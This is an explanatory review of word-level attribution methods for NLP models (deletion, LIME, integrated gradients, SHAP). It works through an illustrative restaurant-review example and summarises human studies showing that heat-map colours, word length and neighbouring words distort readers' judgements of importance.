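# Should NLP models be explained to users word by word? The evidence on word-level attribution and its alternatives

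## What does a word-level explanation show?

A word-level explanation gives each word of a language model's input an *attribution score*, which estimates how much that word contributed to the output. Software usually displays the scores as a *heat map*, with stronger colour behind words with higher scores. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, also call this token-level saliency. A separate procedure computes the explanation after the model has produced its output, and the explanation covers only that output, not the model's behaviour in general.

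The methods behind most heat maps date from the 2010s, and the format is still in use. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that scores each piece of a user's prompt, shows an interactive heat map and uses a second language model to describe the map in prose. It is less settled whether the word is the right *unit of explanation*, the piece of text that receives one score. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether explanations of text models should remain word-level. In their example, a word-level explanation scores "New" and "York" separately, although people read "New York" as one name.

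### From a review to a heat map

Take the restaurant review "Friendly staff, bland gnocchi." and a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. This one outputs the probability that a review is positive. (The review and its numbers are illustrative, not measurements.)

The classifier works on *tokens* rather than words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. Common words tend to stay whole and rarer ones break up, so the review might become seven tokens: "Friendly", "staff", a comma, "bland", "gn", "occhi" and a full stop. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) gives the examples of "grandpa", which splits into "grand" and "pa", and "Himalayas", which splits into "Himal" and "ayas". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding,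 and computes an output from these lists. Suppose the output is 0.30, so the model labels the review negative.

An attribution method now returns one score per token. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, describe such a method as a function that maps *n* tokens to *n* numbers. If the model's average output over many reviews is 0.50, the scores might share out the difference of −0.20 like this:

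| Token | Friendly | staff | , | bland | gn | occhi | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | +0.22 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Few readers would understand a score for "gn", so the software merges the scores for the pieces of a word, but there is no standard rule for doing this. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, adds the scores, which gives "gnocchi" −0.07 and leaves the total for the whole text unchanged. Amara and colleagues suggest either taking the average, here −0.035, or treating all the tokens of a word as one unit from the start. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum, here −0.02. The choice matters most for long or unusual words. *DePass* (2025) notes that scores can disperse across the pieces of a word, such as "Catal" and "onia" in "Catalonia". Adding the scores restores the word's total, but averaging does not.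 Merging may still not be enough, because very fine splitting may limit how well any method of this type can recover faithful scores, according to *The Query Channel* (2026).

The last step is to colour the words according to their scores. Schuff and colleagues vary the saturation of the colour behind each word. When scores can be positive or negative, it is common to use two colours. Ghosh's heat maps show words that raise the model's output in red and words that lower it in blue. In the review, "bland" would be deep blue, "Friendly" medium red, "gnocchi" faint blue, and "staff" almost uncoloured.

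### How methods compute the scores

**Deletion.** The most direct method deletes a word, runs the model again and records the change. Suppose the classifier gives these outputs:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- |
| Friendly staff, bland gnocchi. | 0.30 |
| staff, bland gnocchi. | 0.12 |
| Friendly staff, gnocchi. | 0.76 |
| staff, gnocchi. | 0.46 |

Removing "Friendly" lowers the output by 0.18, so the word scores +0.18. Removing "bland" raises it by 0.46, so that word scores −0.46. This method takes only one extra run per word, but the scores need not add up to the words' combined effect. These two sum to −0.28, while the two words together shift the output by only −0.16. Amara and colleagues also point out that a shortened sentence can be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the missing word was important.

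*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). LIME generates many versions of the text, each with a random selection of words missing, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original text. In the linear model, each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount when it is present, and these amounts are the attribution scores. A limit of *K* words keeps the explanation short enough to read. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier. Its weakness is the linear approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the classifier is highly non-linear even for texts close to the original.

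**Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. Used alone, it can miss an important word. Once the output has levelled off, a tiny change to "bland" makes no difference, and the gradient is near zero even if the word settled the result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients* to get round this. Their method starts from a neutral baseline, moves in a straight line to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

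$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model's output, *x* the real input, *x′* the baseline, *i* one of the input numbers, and *α* the fraction of the way from baseline to input. For text, the original paper recommends a baseline in which every embedding consists of zeros. The scores add up to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*, the difference between the two outputs, and in practice 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral to within 5%. The formula gives a score for each number in an embedding, so these scores must be merged into one per token. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways to do this, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The mean keeps the sign, but the L2 norm is never negative and so cannot show whether a word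 counted for or against the output.

**Shapley values.** In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a reward fairly among players who earned it together. For a text, the players are the words or tokens and the reward is the model's output. The *Shapley value* of a part is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the parts could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

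In this formula, *F* is the set of all parts, |*F*| is their number, *i* is the part being scored, *S* is any group of the other parts, and *f(S)* is the output when only the parts in *S* are present. The term in square brackets is the change in the output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

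The table of shortened reviews provides a small worked example, with "Friendly" and "bland" as the only players and the other words fixed. Adding "Friendly" first raises the output from 0.46 to 0.76, a gain of 0.30. Adding it after "bland" raises the output from 0.12 to 0.30, a gain of 0.18. The average is +0.24. The same steps give "bland" −0.34 and −0.46, an average of −0.40. The two averages sum to −0.16, which is exactly the combined effect of the two words, whereas their deletion scores did not sum to that effect.

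Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a framework called SHAP on this idea. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes the same or more. The sum starts from a base value, the model's average output. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, illustrate this with the text "Sorry! I wish that went better", where the base value is 0.5, the output is 0.29, and the word scores add up to the difference.

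Exact computation is rarely feasible, because seven tokens have 128 possible subsets and thirty have more than a billion. The usual approximation for an arbitrary model is *KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee derived by changing the weights in LIME's linear fit. It gives most weight to versions with almost all tokens present or almost all missing, whereas LIME favours versions close to the original. With seven tokens, a version with one token left, or with one missing, weighs ten times as much as a version with three left. KernelSHAP estimates all the scores in a single regression, but Mosca and colleagues call it the slowest method in the SHAP family, because it works without any assumptions about the model's structure.

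### Where a heat map can go wrong

A word's score may not describe the model accurately, the display may not show the score accurately, and the reader may misread the display. These failures are independent, so fixing one does not fix the others.

Attribution methods give different scores for the same text and the same model, which already casts doubt on the scores. Some of these differences arise because the methods define credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it determined the result, while Shapley values give each input half. The researchers think preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Other differences look more like errors. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that some attribution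 methods systematically favour certain words or positions in the text. If a method tends to give high scores near the end of the input, "gnocchi" will look influential whatever the model did with it. A list of separate scores also has no obvious way to show the effects words have in combination.

The way scores are scaled can distort the display. The largest Shapley-based score in the material of Jacovi and colleagues was 0.405, so they divided every score by 0.405 to use the full range of colour. On that scale "bland", at 0.38, would have 94% of full saturation. A program that rescaled each review separately would give it 100%, and would give the same 100% to the top word of a review in which no word scored above 0.02. Some displays replace the shades with a plain highlight for every word above a threshold. Amara and colleagues object that this discards most of the information about relative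 importance, and that someone has to choose the threshold by judgement.

Readers can misinterpret a word-level explanation even when the scores are accurate and the display is honest. Schuff and colleagues describe someone who discounts a strongly coloured punctuation mark because punctuation would not matter to a person judging the same sentence. They treat this as a separate question from whether the scores are right. In their main study, they assigned the colours at random, so the study tested only whether participants understood the importance each colour was meant to convey, not how a model behaved.

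### How researchers judge an explanation

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. *Plausibility* is how convincing or human-like the explanation seems to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Most people would accept a heat map with "bland" in deep blue as a good reason for a negative label. If the classifier had instead learned that reviews mentioning gnocchi tend to be negative, the heat map would be plausible but unfaithful. Human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell what the model relied on would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and they argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

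Two common tests of faithfulness come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's probability for its chosen label drops when the parts marked important are removed, and higher is better. The classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.70, and removing "bland" lowers it to 0.24, so comprehensiveness is 0.46. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only the marked parts remain, and lower is better. If "bland" alone yields 0.66, sufficiency is 0.04. A heat map scores tokens without marking a definite set as important, so DeYoung and colleagues run each test on the highest-scoring tokens, for instance the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results.

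Both tests use texts with words removed, so they share deletion's problem with strange inputs. They can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that inflates both measures without changing how well the model does its task. On one dataset of medical articles, it raised the comprehensiveness of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65 while the model's F1, a standard measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. A good result on these tests is some evidence that an explanation is faithful, but not proof.

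*Simulatability* is how much an explanation improves someone's predictions of the model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes the two usual tests. In forward simulation, a person sees a review with its heat map and predicts the label. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the review, the heat map and the label, then predicts the output for an altered text such as "Friendly staff, superb gnocchi." Both tests measure how much better people predict with the heat map than others do without it. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them in such tests, so plausibility does not imply simulatability.

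Usefulness in a task does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the heat maps would accurately describe the model.

### Who reads the explanation

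*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) lists developers, regulators, managers and end users among the people who need to understand a model's decisions. For heat maps over text, the most important differences are between developers, domain experts and lay users.

Developers want to find faults in their models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A developer who notices such a pattern can check whether the attribution score was right by running the model on altered questions.

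Domain experts, such as doctors or journalists, know the subject but usually not the model. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees which symptoms counted for and against a diagnosis of flu and decides whether to accept it. The doctor can judge whether those reasons are plausible but has little way to tell whether the model used them. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a harder case, in which a judge reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and they cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily.

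Lay users have neither kind of knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues thought a few weighted words might suit them better than a more technical explanation, which is part of the heat map's appeal. But a customer who sees just one coloured review will probably take the colours at face value. The 2022 and 2023 studies recruited laypeople through a crowdsourcing site, so their evidence applies most directly to this audience, and only with some caution to the other two.

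## Do readers take from the colours what the scores say?

Readers of a heat map judge a word's importance mostly by its colour, but other properties of the text also affect their judgement. The main evidence comes from three experiments by Schuff and colleagues. Colour and word length both affected ratings of importance in all three, and eight other properties did in at least one. Most of the other effects were small compared with that of colour.

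The researchers looked for three kinds of bias. A reader with a *belief bias* judges the model by their own reasoning, like the one who discounts a coloured punctuation mark. A *visual bias* comes from the display, for example because a long word has a larger patch of colour than a short one. *Learning effects* are changes in a reader's judgement as they see more explanations.

### The rating task

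The first experiment used 150 short sentences from English online reviews. Participants saw each sentence with shades of red behind its words. The model's supposed task was to classify the sentence as positive or negative. For "Great Service, Thanks Don.", the question was "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'Don' was to the model?", where 1 meant "not important at all" and 7 meant "very important".

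Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person rated one randomly chosen word per sentence, which produced 7,500 ratings. The researchers added three trap sentences to check attention and replaced the one person who failed all three. They used a fixed-width font, so the coloured area behind a word was proportional to its length. They gave no practice round because they wanted to observe any learning effects.

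The scores behind the colours were random and new for each participant. Random scores covered the whole range of intensities evenly. They were also used because a model's reasoning may itself make no sense to people, so a test of how people read explanations should include some that look senseless. Random scores also make the ratings easier to interpret. With a good sentiment classifier, an attribution method would tend to give emotional words the strongest colours, so if readers rated "wonderful" highly, nobody could tell whether they were following the colour or their own view of the word.

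### How the analysis separates colour from other influences

A given shade of red has no correct rating, so the researchers compared ratings with each other instead of counting errors. If readers respond only to colour, two words with the same colour should get the same rating on average, however long the words are and wherever they appear. The researchers tested this with a statistical model called an *ordinal generalized additive mixed model* (GAMM).

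"Ordinal" means that the model treats the ratings as ordered categories, so the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 6 to 7. In the model, each reader has an underlying impression of importance on a continuous scale, and cut points divide this scale into the seven ratings. In the English experiment the estimated cut points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22. An impression of 6 lies between 5.15 and 7.10, so it corresponds to a rating of 5.

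"Additive" means that the impression is a sum of separate contributions. In simplified form:

$$\text{impression} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + u_j + v_j \cdot \text{colour}$$

Each *f* is a curve estimated from the data, so an effect can rise, level off or reverse. The fitting procedure penalises complicated curves and flattens a curve completely if the data don't support an effect. The full model also has terms for pairs of factors that act together, such as colour and word length.

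"Mixed" means the model allows for differences between individual participants and sentences. *u<sub>j</sub>* is participant *j*'s tendency to give high or low ratings, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is how much more or less strongly than average that participant responds to colour. Both varied significantly between participants in the English experiment, so people inferred different levels of importance from the same shade.

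If colour alone influenced readers' ratings, every curve except *f*<sub>1</sub> would be flat. If any other curve is not flat, readers rated equally coloured words differently. One can conclude this without deciding which ratings were right.

### What changed the ratings besides colour

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, longer German sentences and a model that supposedly checked facts, and collected 3,750 ratings. The third experiment used English reviews again, with 60 new participants and 150 new sentences, but this time the scores came from integrated gradients applied to a real sentiment classifier. Each participant saw 50 sentences as ordinary heat maps, 50 as heat maps with corrected colours and 50 as bar charts, which produced 9,000 ratings in total. The table covers only the ordinary heat maps, about a third of that total.

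| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | significant | significant | significant |
| Word length | significant | significant | significant |
| Sentence length | significant | significant | no |
| Position in the session | significant | significant | no |
| Saliency rank (a word's place in the order of colours in its sentence) | significant | no | significant |
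| Sentiment of the word | significant | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | significant |
| Position in the sentence | no | significant | no |
| Capital letters | no | significant | no |
| Grammatical role | no | significant | no |

A "no" in the last two columns is weak evidence that a factor has no effect, because those columns are based on far fewer ratings than the first.

**Word length** was the only factor besides colour that was significant in all three experiments. In the first, importance ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. In the restaurant review "Friendly staff, bland gnocchi.", "Friendly" (eight letters) would therefore tend to seem slightly more important than "bland" (five) if both had the same colour. Longer words have a larger patch of colour, which plausibly explains the rise but cannot explain the fall. The effect of length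 also varied with colour, word frequency and position in the session, and the researchers left part of this pattern for later work to explain. In German the ratings levelled off at around 15 letters instead of falling, perhaps because German words are longer.

**Sentence length and saliency rank.** Readers gave words lower ratings in longer sentences. Longer sentences usually contain a wider range of shades, and the researchers think readers hold back their highest ratings when they don't know what the strongest possible colour looks like. A word could also seem less important when other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own shade stayed the same. Some participants commented that they judged words this way. One gave "Absolutely" a 3 in "Absolutely amazing job!" because it appeared to be the third darkest word.

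This relative reading is not clearly a mistake. Someone who wants to know which word mattered most in a single review needs only the order of the colours. Relative reading does mislead people who compare different texts, because they take the same shade to mean a different amount of influence in each one. An auditor looking through many explanations would be more likely to make this error than a customer looking at one.

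Ratings in the first experiment rose throughout the session and had not levelled off after 150 sentences. The German ratings levelled off about halfway through. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people rate cautiously at first, to leave room for more extreme cases, and adjust once they have seen more colours. Most lay users see only a few explanations, so they may never get past the cautious stage.

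Strongly positive and strongly negative words seemed more important to participants than neutral words of the same colour, and slightly positive words seemed least important. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to judge what mattered to the model, so they partly substitute the easier question of what would matter to themselves. One participant, who saw a red full stop after "Room was amazing", gave it a 3 and commented that they were unsure why it would be important even though the AI had coloured it red.

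That comment could also mean that the participant noticed and understood the colour but did not fully believe it. The question asked what people *thought* was important to the model, so it was reasonable to discount an odd explanation, and random colours produce many odd explanations. With integrated gradients, which should look more sensible, the sentiment effect narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The German results give belief bias some further support. Readers there gave higher ratings to numerals and expressions of time, such as "today", and both matter when a person checks a fact. It is still unclear how much of this effect is misreading and how much is distrust. The effect of word length is easier to interpret, because a word's length gives readers little reason to doubt its colour.

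In their comments, some participants also treated a very faint colour as different in kind from no visible colour, although both reflected low, almost equal scores. One person, who saw no obvious colour on a surname, wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" it.

### How large are the distortions?

With more than 7,000 ratings, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so *p*-values give little idea of its size. The effect plots are more useful, and they appear with their scales in Schuff's doctoral thesis, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (2024). In the first experiment, the curve for colour runs from near 0 to about 10 on the underlying scale. The curves for word length, sentence length, position in the session, saliency rank and sentiment each span less than about 1 unit.

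The cut points between ratings are about 2 units apart, so each of these distortions moved a rating by half a point at most, while colour alone could move it across most of the seven-point scale. The effect of colour is roughly linear, so a distortion of 0.8 units equals a change in saturation of about 8 percentage points. That is too small to make a pale word look like the main reason for a decision, but it could easily reverse the apparent order of two words with similar scores. Several small distortions can also add up when they push ratings in the same direction.

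The effects could be larger in the German experiment. The axes of the plots for word length, sentence length and the other numerical factors span about 2 to 2.5 units, including the margins of uncertainty, while the cut points are only 1.3 to 2.1 units apart. A word entirely in capitals scored 1.91 units higher than a word in lower case, or roughly one rating point, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.96). Numerals scored 1.39 units higher than punctuation marks, and expressions of time 1.70 units higher. Because the experiment had only 25 participants, these figures are better evidence that such effects exist than of their size.

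### Two repairs that keep the word as the unit

Both repairs in the third experiment left the attribution scores and the words unchanged and altered only the display.

**Bar charts.** The first repair replaces the colour behind each word with a bar above it. Every bar has the same width, so long words no longer get more ink. The bars also share a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so readers can compare each one with a maximum that is always visible. The word-length effect disappeared, and its curve was almost exactly flat. The researchers had expected the fixed maximum to remove the effect of saliency rank as well, but that effect remained. Apparently readers still compared words with each other despite the absolute scale.

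**Colour correction.** The second repair keeps the heat map and changes its colours to cancel the distortions in advance. It uses the GAMM from the first experiment to predict how important each word will seem to readers:

1. The program predicts the importance a reader will see in the word, given its current colour, its length, its sentiment, the length of the sentence and the other factors.
2. It predicts the importance that the word's *original* colour would convey in a neutral reference context.
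3. It subtracts the second prediction from the first. A positive result means that the word will seem too important, and a negative result means that it will not seem important enough.
4. It makes the word slightly paler in the first case and slightly darker in the second, and then moves to the next word.
5. It goes through the sentence many times, in smaller and smaller steps. The repetition is necessary because a new colour for one word changes the saliency rank of the others.

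Readers differ, so each prediction is an average over all 7,500 combinations of participant and sentence in the first experiment. In one example review, which contained "many thanks", the company name "2scompany" and an ellipsis, the program made "thanks" paler and everything else darker.

By its own predictions, the procedure removed all of the bias in "Horrible service." and 84.3% in "I remain unhappy." Tests with readers were less encouraging. The curve for position in the session became flat, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success. However, the drift over the session was not significant in the ordinary heat maps of this experiment either (*p* = 0.26), so there was little clear drift to remove. The correction also replaced the old word-length effect with a different one that the researchers call equally distorting. Some influences were significant only in the corrected version:

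| Factor with a significant effect in the third experiment | Ordinary heat map | Corrected heat map | Bar chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
| Position in the session | no | no | yes |
| Saliency rank | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | no | yes |
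| Capital letters | no | yes | no |

Some of the significant effects may be tiny, so the number of significant factors does not measure the total distortion. Even so, these results give little support to the claim that the corrected heat map was easier to read accurately than the ordinary one. The corrected heat map also raised ratings overall by 1.11 units, more than half a rating point, while bar charts lowered them by 0.60.

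The choice of reference context may be part of the problem. To find a neutral one, the researchers generated 10,001 random combinations of word and sentence properties and took the one with the median predicted importance. The result was a word of 24.6 letters in a sentence of about four words. They had removed all words of 20 letters or more before fitting the GAMM, so its predictions for such a word are extrapolations. A more basic problem is that the procedure can give two words with the same attribution score different colours, so a user who checks the colours against a legend will read off the wrong scores.

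Bar charts therefore look like the better fix, but they may have a visual bias of their own. Schuff describes earlier research on "within-the-bar bias", in which people treat values inside a bar as more likely than values the same distance above its top. This bias could make readers underestimate the scores, which would fit the lower ratings in the third experiment.

A follow-up with 200 participants used a simple classifier that adds up fixed scores for words, so the displayed scores were accurate by design. People who saw heat maps felt better able to predict the classifier than people who saw bar charts, but their predictions were not significantly better. The experiment could not show whether the heat maps created false confidence or the bar charts weakened justified confidence. Schuff now recommends filling the empty space above each bar with a second colour, a recommendation based on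 another team's research on bar-chart design.

### Do other displays and other readers give the same result?

Saliency maps over images raise similar questions about display. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared three ways to show which parts of a photograph influenced a classifier: a plain mask that reveals only the areas above a threshold, contour lines, and a heat map. Ninety people took part, 30 for each display. On each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of the same saliency map, each with different display settings, and selected every version that captured a particular object well.

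Participants used the finer detail. As the overlap between the saliency map and the object increased, the number of accepted versions rose almost twice as fast with contours or a heat map as with a plain mask. Zhao and colleagues suggest that readers of the more detailed displays could ignore weakly marked areas, whereas a mask makes everything above the threshold look equally important. If the same is true of text, this supports Amara and colleagues' objection to plain highlights. Participants made similar judgements with contours and heat maps, but reported more mental effort with contours.

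People were also more tolerant of saliency maps that covered the object and spilled over its edges than of maps that covered just part of it, accepting an average of 3.59 of the nine versions in the first case and 2.41 in the second. They accepted fewer versions when the saliency values were widely spread across the map, especially if the map also spilled over the object.

Participants in the image study judged whether a map fitted an object they could see, whereas readers in the text experiments judged how important a word had been to a model. The image study therefore supports the general finding that a designer's choice of display affects how people judge an explanation, even when the underlying scores are the same, but it does not confirm any specific distortion, such as the one from word length.

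Schuff also reports a later experiment with Wikipedia sentences, the closest thing to a replication for text. Word length, position in the session, capital letters and grammatical role again had significant effects, with both random and Shapley-based scores. The effects of sentence length and saliency rank did not reappear with random scores. Much the same team ran this experiment, so it extends the results to new material but is not an independent check.

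None of these studies tested developers or domain experts as a group. Schuff and colleagues urge others to repeat their method with each intended audience before trusting a display, and Zhao and colleagues think machine-learning researchers might read saliency maps differently because they know more about how models behave. The three biases give some reason to expect mixed results. A developer who knows that classifiers can rely on punctuation has less reason to dismiss a full stop highlighted in red. A doctor may have stronger opinions than a layperson about which words in a medical note should matter, and so may be more prone to belief bias. There is no obvious reason why technical knowledge would stop readers from being influenced by the larger patch of colour behind a longer word.

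## Does the colour of one word change how its neighbours are read?

One participant in the 2022 study gave the word "it" the highest rating, 7, in the review "Listened to my problem and took care of it." According to Schuff's thesis, the participant had a reservation about this rating. They considered "it" meaningless outside the phrase "care of it", but the blanks between the words had no colour, so "I have to think that AI is judging 'it' by itself."

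This reader noticed that the phrase and the display suggested different things, and went with the display. Other readers may mix the two without noticing. Jacovi and colleagues therefore tested whether the colour of one word changes how important the next word seems. Suppose that in their example sentence, about a company headquartered in New York since 2013, "New" is dark and "York" is pale. Readers who take "New York" as one name might attribute some of the importance of "New" to "York", even though the explanation gives "York" a low score.

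### The experiment

Jacovi and colleagues used the same rating task as in 2022 with 150 new sentences from Wikipedia, which is full of names and other multi-word expressions. They told participants that a model was deciding whether each sentence was fact or non-fact.

They ran the study twice, colouring the words by random scores in the first experiment and by SHAP scores in the second. The SHAP scores were computed for a real language model used as a fact-checker. For the first experiment they recruited 76 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the ratings of the 64 who passed the attention checks. All 36 participants in the second experiment passed. Everyone came from an English-speaking country.

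The first and last words of a sentence have only one neighbour, so the researchers dropped ratings of those words, which made up 11.7% of the total. They dropped another 1.8% because the answer came implausibly fast or the word had more than 20 letters. The paper's final count of 9,489 ratings is hard to reconcile with these percentages, because the 64 participants produced 9,600 ratings and the exclusions should have left about 8,300.

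The analysis used the same type of statistical model as in 2022, with four new terms for the neighbours. Left and right neighbours each have two terms, one for neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word and one for those that don't. Each term estimates how a word's rating shifts with the difference between its neighbour's score and its own, and the shift can depend on how dark the rated word is.

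### Which word pairs count as phrases

Jacovi and colleagues call two adjacent words a *chunk* if the pair passes both a grammatical and a statistical test.

The grammatical test uses a parser, a program that draws a sentence as a tree in which words join into small groups and small groups into larger ones. Each group is a *constituent*. A pair of words passes if both belong to the same constituent one level up in the tree. "Highly developed" and "4 million" pass, but so does "the city", which few people would call a fixed expression.

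The statistical test measures how strongly two words go together in 7 million Wikipedia sentences. Take all adjacent word pairs in these sentences and count four things: how often the first word comes directly before the second (*a*), how often the first word comes before some other word (*b*), how often some other word comes before the second (*c*), and how many pairs contain neither word in its place (*d*). The measure is

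$$\varphi^2 = \frac{(ad - bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

φ² is 0 if the words are independent and 1 if each occurs only with the other. Suppose that, in a million pairs, "ice" comes first 100 times, "hockey" comes second 80 times, and they occur together 60 times. Then φ² is about 0.45. If "the" comes first 60,000 times, "city" comes second 300 times, and they occur together 150 times, "the city" is the more frequent pair, but its φ² is only about 0.001 because "the" comes before so many other words.

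A chunk must pass the grammatical test and have a φ² above the 87.5th percentile. The φ² threshold alone is not enough, because pairs such as "has been" and "footballer who" also have a high φ².

### Assimilation and contrast

The researchers found two opposite effects and named them with terms from psychology. In *assimilation*, people rate a word as closer in importance to its neighbour. If "York" is medium red, it seems more important than its colour implies when "New" is darker, and less important when "New" is paler. In the *contrast* effect, people rate the word as further in importance from its neighbour. A medium-red "York" seems less important when the "since" after it is dark than when it is pale.

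With random scores, neighbours outside the rated word's chunk produced contrast, whether they were on its left or right. Within a chunk such as "New York", the colour of "New" produced assimilation in how people read "York", but only if "York" had a medium shade, between 25% and 75% of full saturation. The colour of "York" had no detectable effect on how they read "New".

With SHAP scores it was the other way round:

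| Neighbour of the rated word | *p*, random scores | Effect, random scores | *p*, SHAP scores | Effect, SHAP scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, not in a chunk | 0.002 | contrast | 0.37 | none detected |
| Left, in a chunk | 0.038 | assimilation for medium shades | 0.49 | none detected |
| Right, not in a chunk | 0.049 | contrast | 0.06 | none detected |
| Right, in a chunk | 0.578 | none detected | 0.01 | assimilation for pale words, contrast for medium shades |

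No type of neighbour had a significant effect in both experiments. Jacovi and colleagues still think the second experiment broadly confirms the first. In both, left and right neighbours differed, chunks differed from other pairs, the shade of the rated word mattered, and both assimilation and contrast occurred. They suspect that the directions of the effects changed because SHAP scores depend on each other. Random scores for "New" and "York" are unrelated, whereas SHAP scores for neighbouring words may be related. SHAP scores also cover the range of shades unevenly. This explanation is reasonable but untested. The second experiment also had little more than half as many participants, so it could have missed effects that the first detected.

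The effects with random scores were small. On the statistical model's underlying scale, the estimates span about 1 unit for left neighbours in a chunk, 0.6 for left neighbours outside a chunk, and 0.3 for right neighbours outside a chunk. If one rating step was roughly 2 units wide, as in the first English experiment of 2022, the largest of these effects moved a rating by about half a point. The one significant effect with SHAP scores looks larger, at about 2.5 units, but it is based on fewer ratings.

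### Did the earlier distortions reappear?

Several of the distortions from 2022 reappeared in these experiments, including the effect of word length. The effect of capital letters is less certain than Jacovi and colleagues report. It was significant in the experiment with random scores (*p* = 0.042), but not in the one with SHAP scores (*p* = 0.71 in their detailed results).

Saliency rank was significant with SHAP scores (*p* = 0.002) but not with random ones (*p* = 0.115). A word's rank depends on the saliency of the other words, so it may explain less once a statistical model has separate terms for the two nearest words. This could partly account for the weaker result.

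### Why would neighbours matter?

Jacovi and colleagues explain the two effects with a theory of social judgement. According to Förster, Liberman and Kuschel (2008), in *The Effect of Global Versus Local Processing Styles on Assimilation Versus Contrast*, people assimilate information that they include in a category and contrast information that they exclude from it. People who attend to the whole (global processing) tend to include information, while people who attend to details (local processing) tend to exclude it. For example, the theory predicts that someone who has just encountered the idea of aggression will rate a stranger as more aggressive after a task that encourages global processing, and as less aggressive after one that encourages local processing. In a heat map, a phrase such as "New York" would prompt readers to look at the whole and merge the two colours, while unrelated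 neighbours would prompt them to look at single words and compare the colours.

The theory has fared badly in replications. Ijzerman, Ropovik and colleagues, in *Many Labs 5* (2020), repeated one of the original experiments with 1,460 participants and teams from nine universities. They used two protocols, one revised to give the effect a better chance, and the judgements in both were inconsistent with the original result. FORRT's *The effect of global versus local processing styles on assimilation versus contrast*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three failed attempts and no successful one, though two of the three belong to Many Labs 5. These failures make the theory a poor basis for predicting what readers would do with a different display, but they don't cast doubt on the ratings that Jacovi and colleagues collected.

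The SHAP results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Neighbours in the same position and the same kind of phrase produced assimilation when the rated word was pale and contrast when it was darker. The theory would have to explain why readers switched from global to local processing as the rated word got darker.

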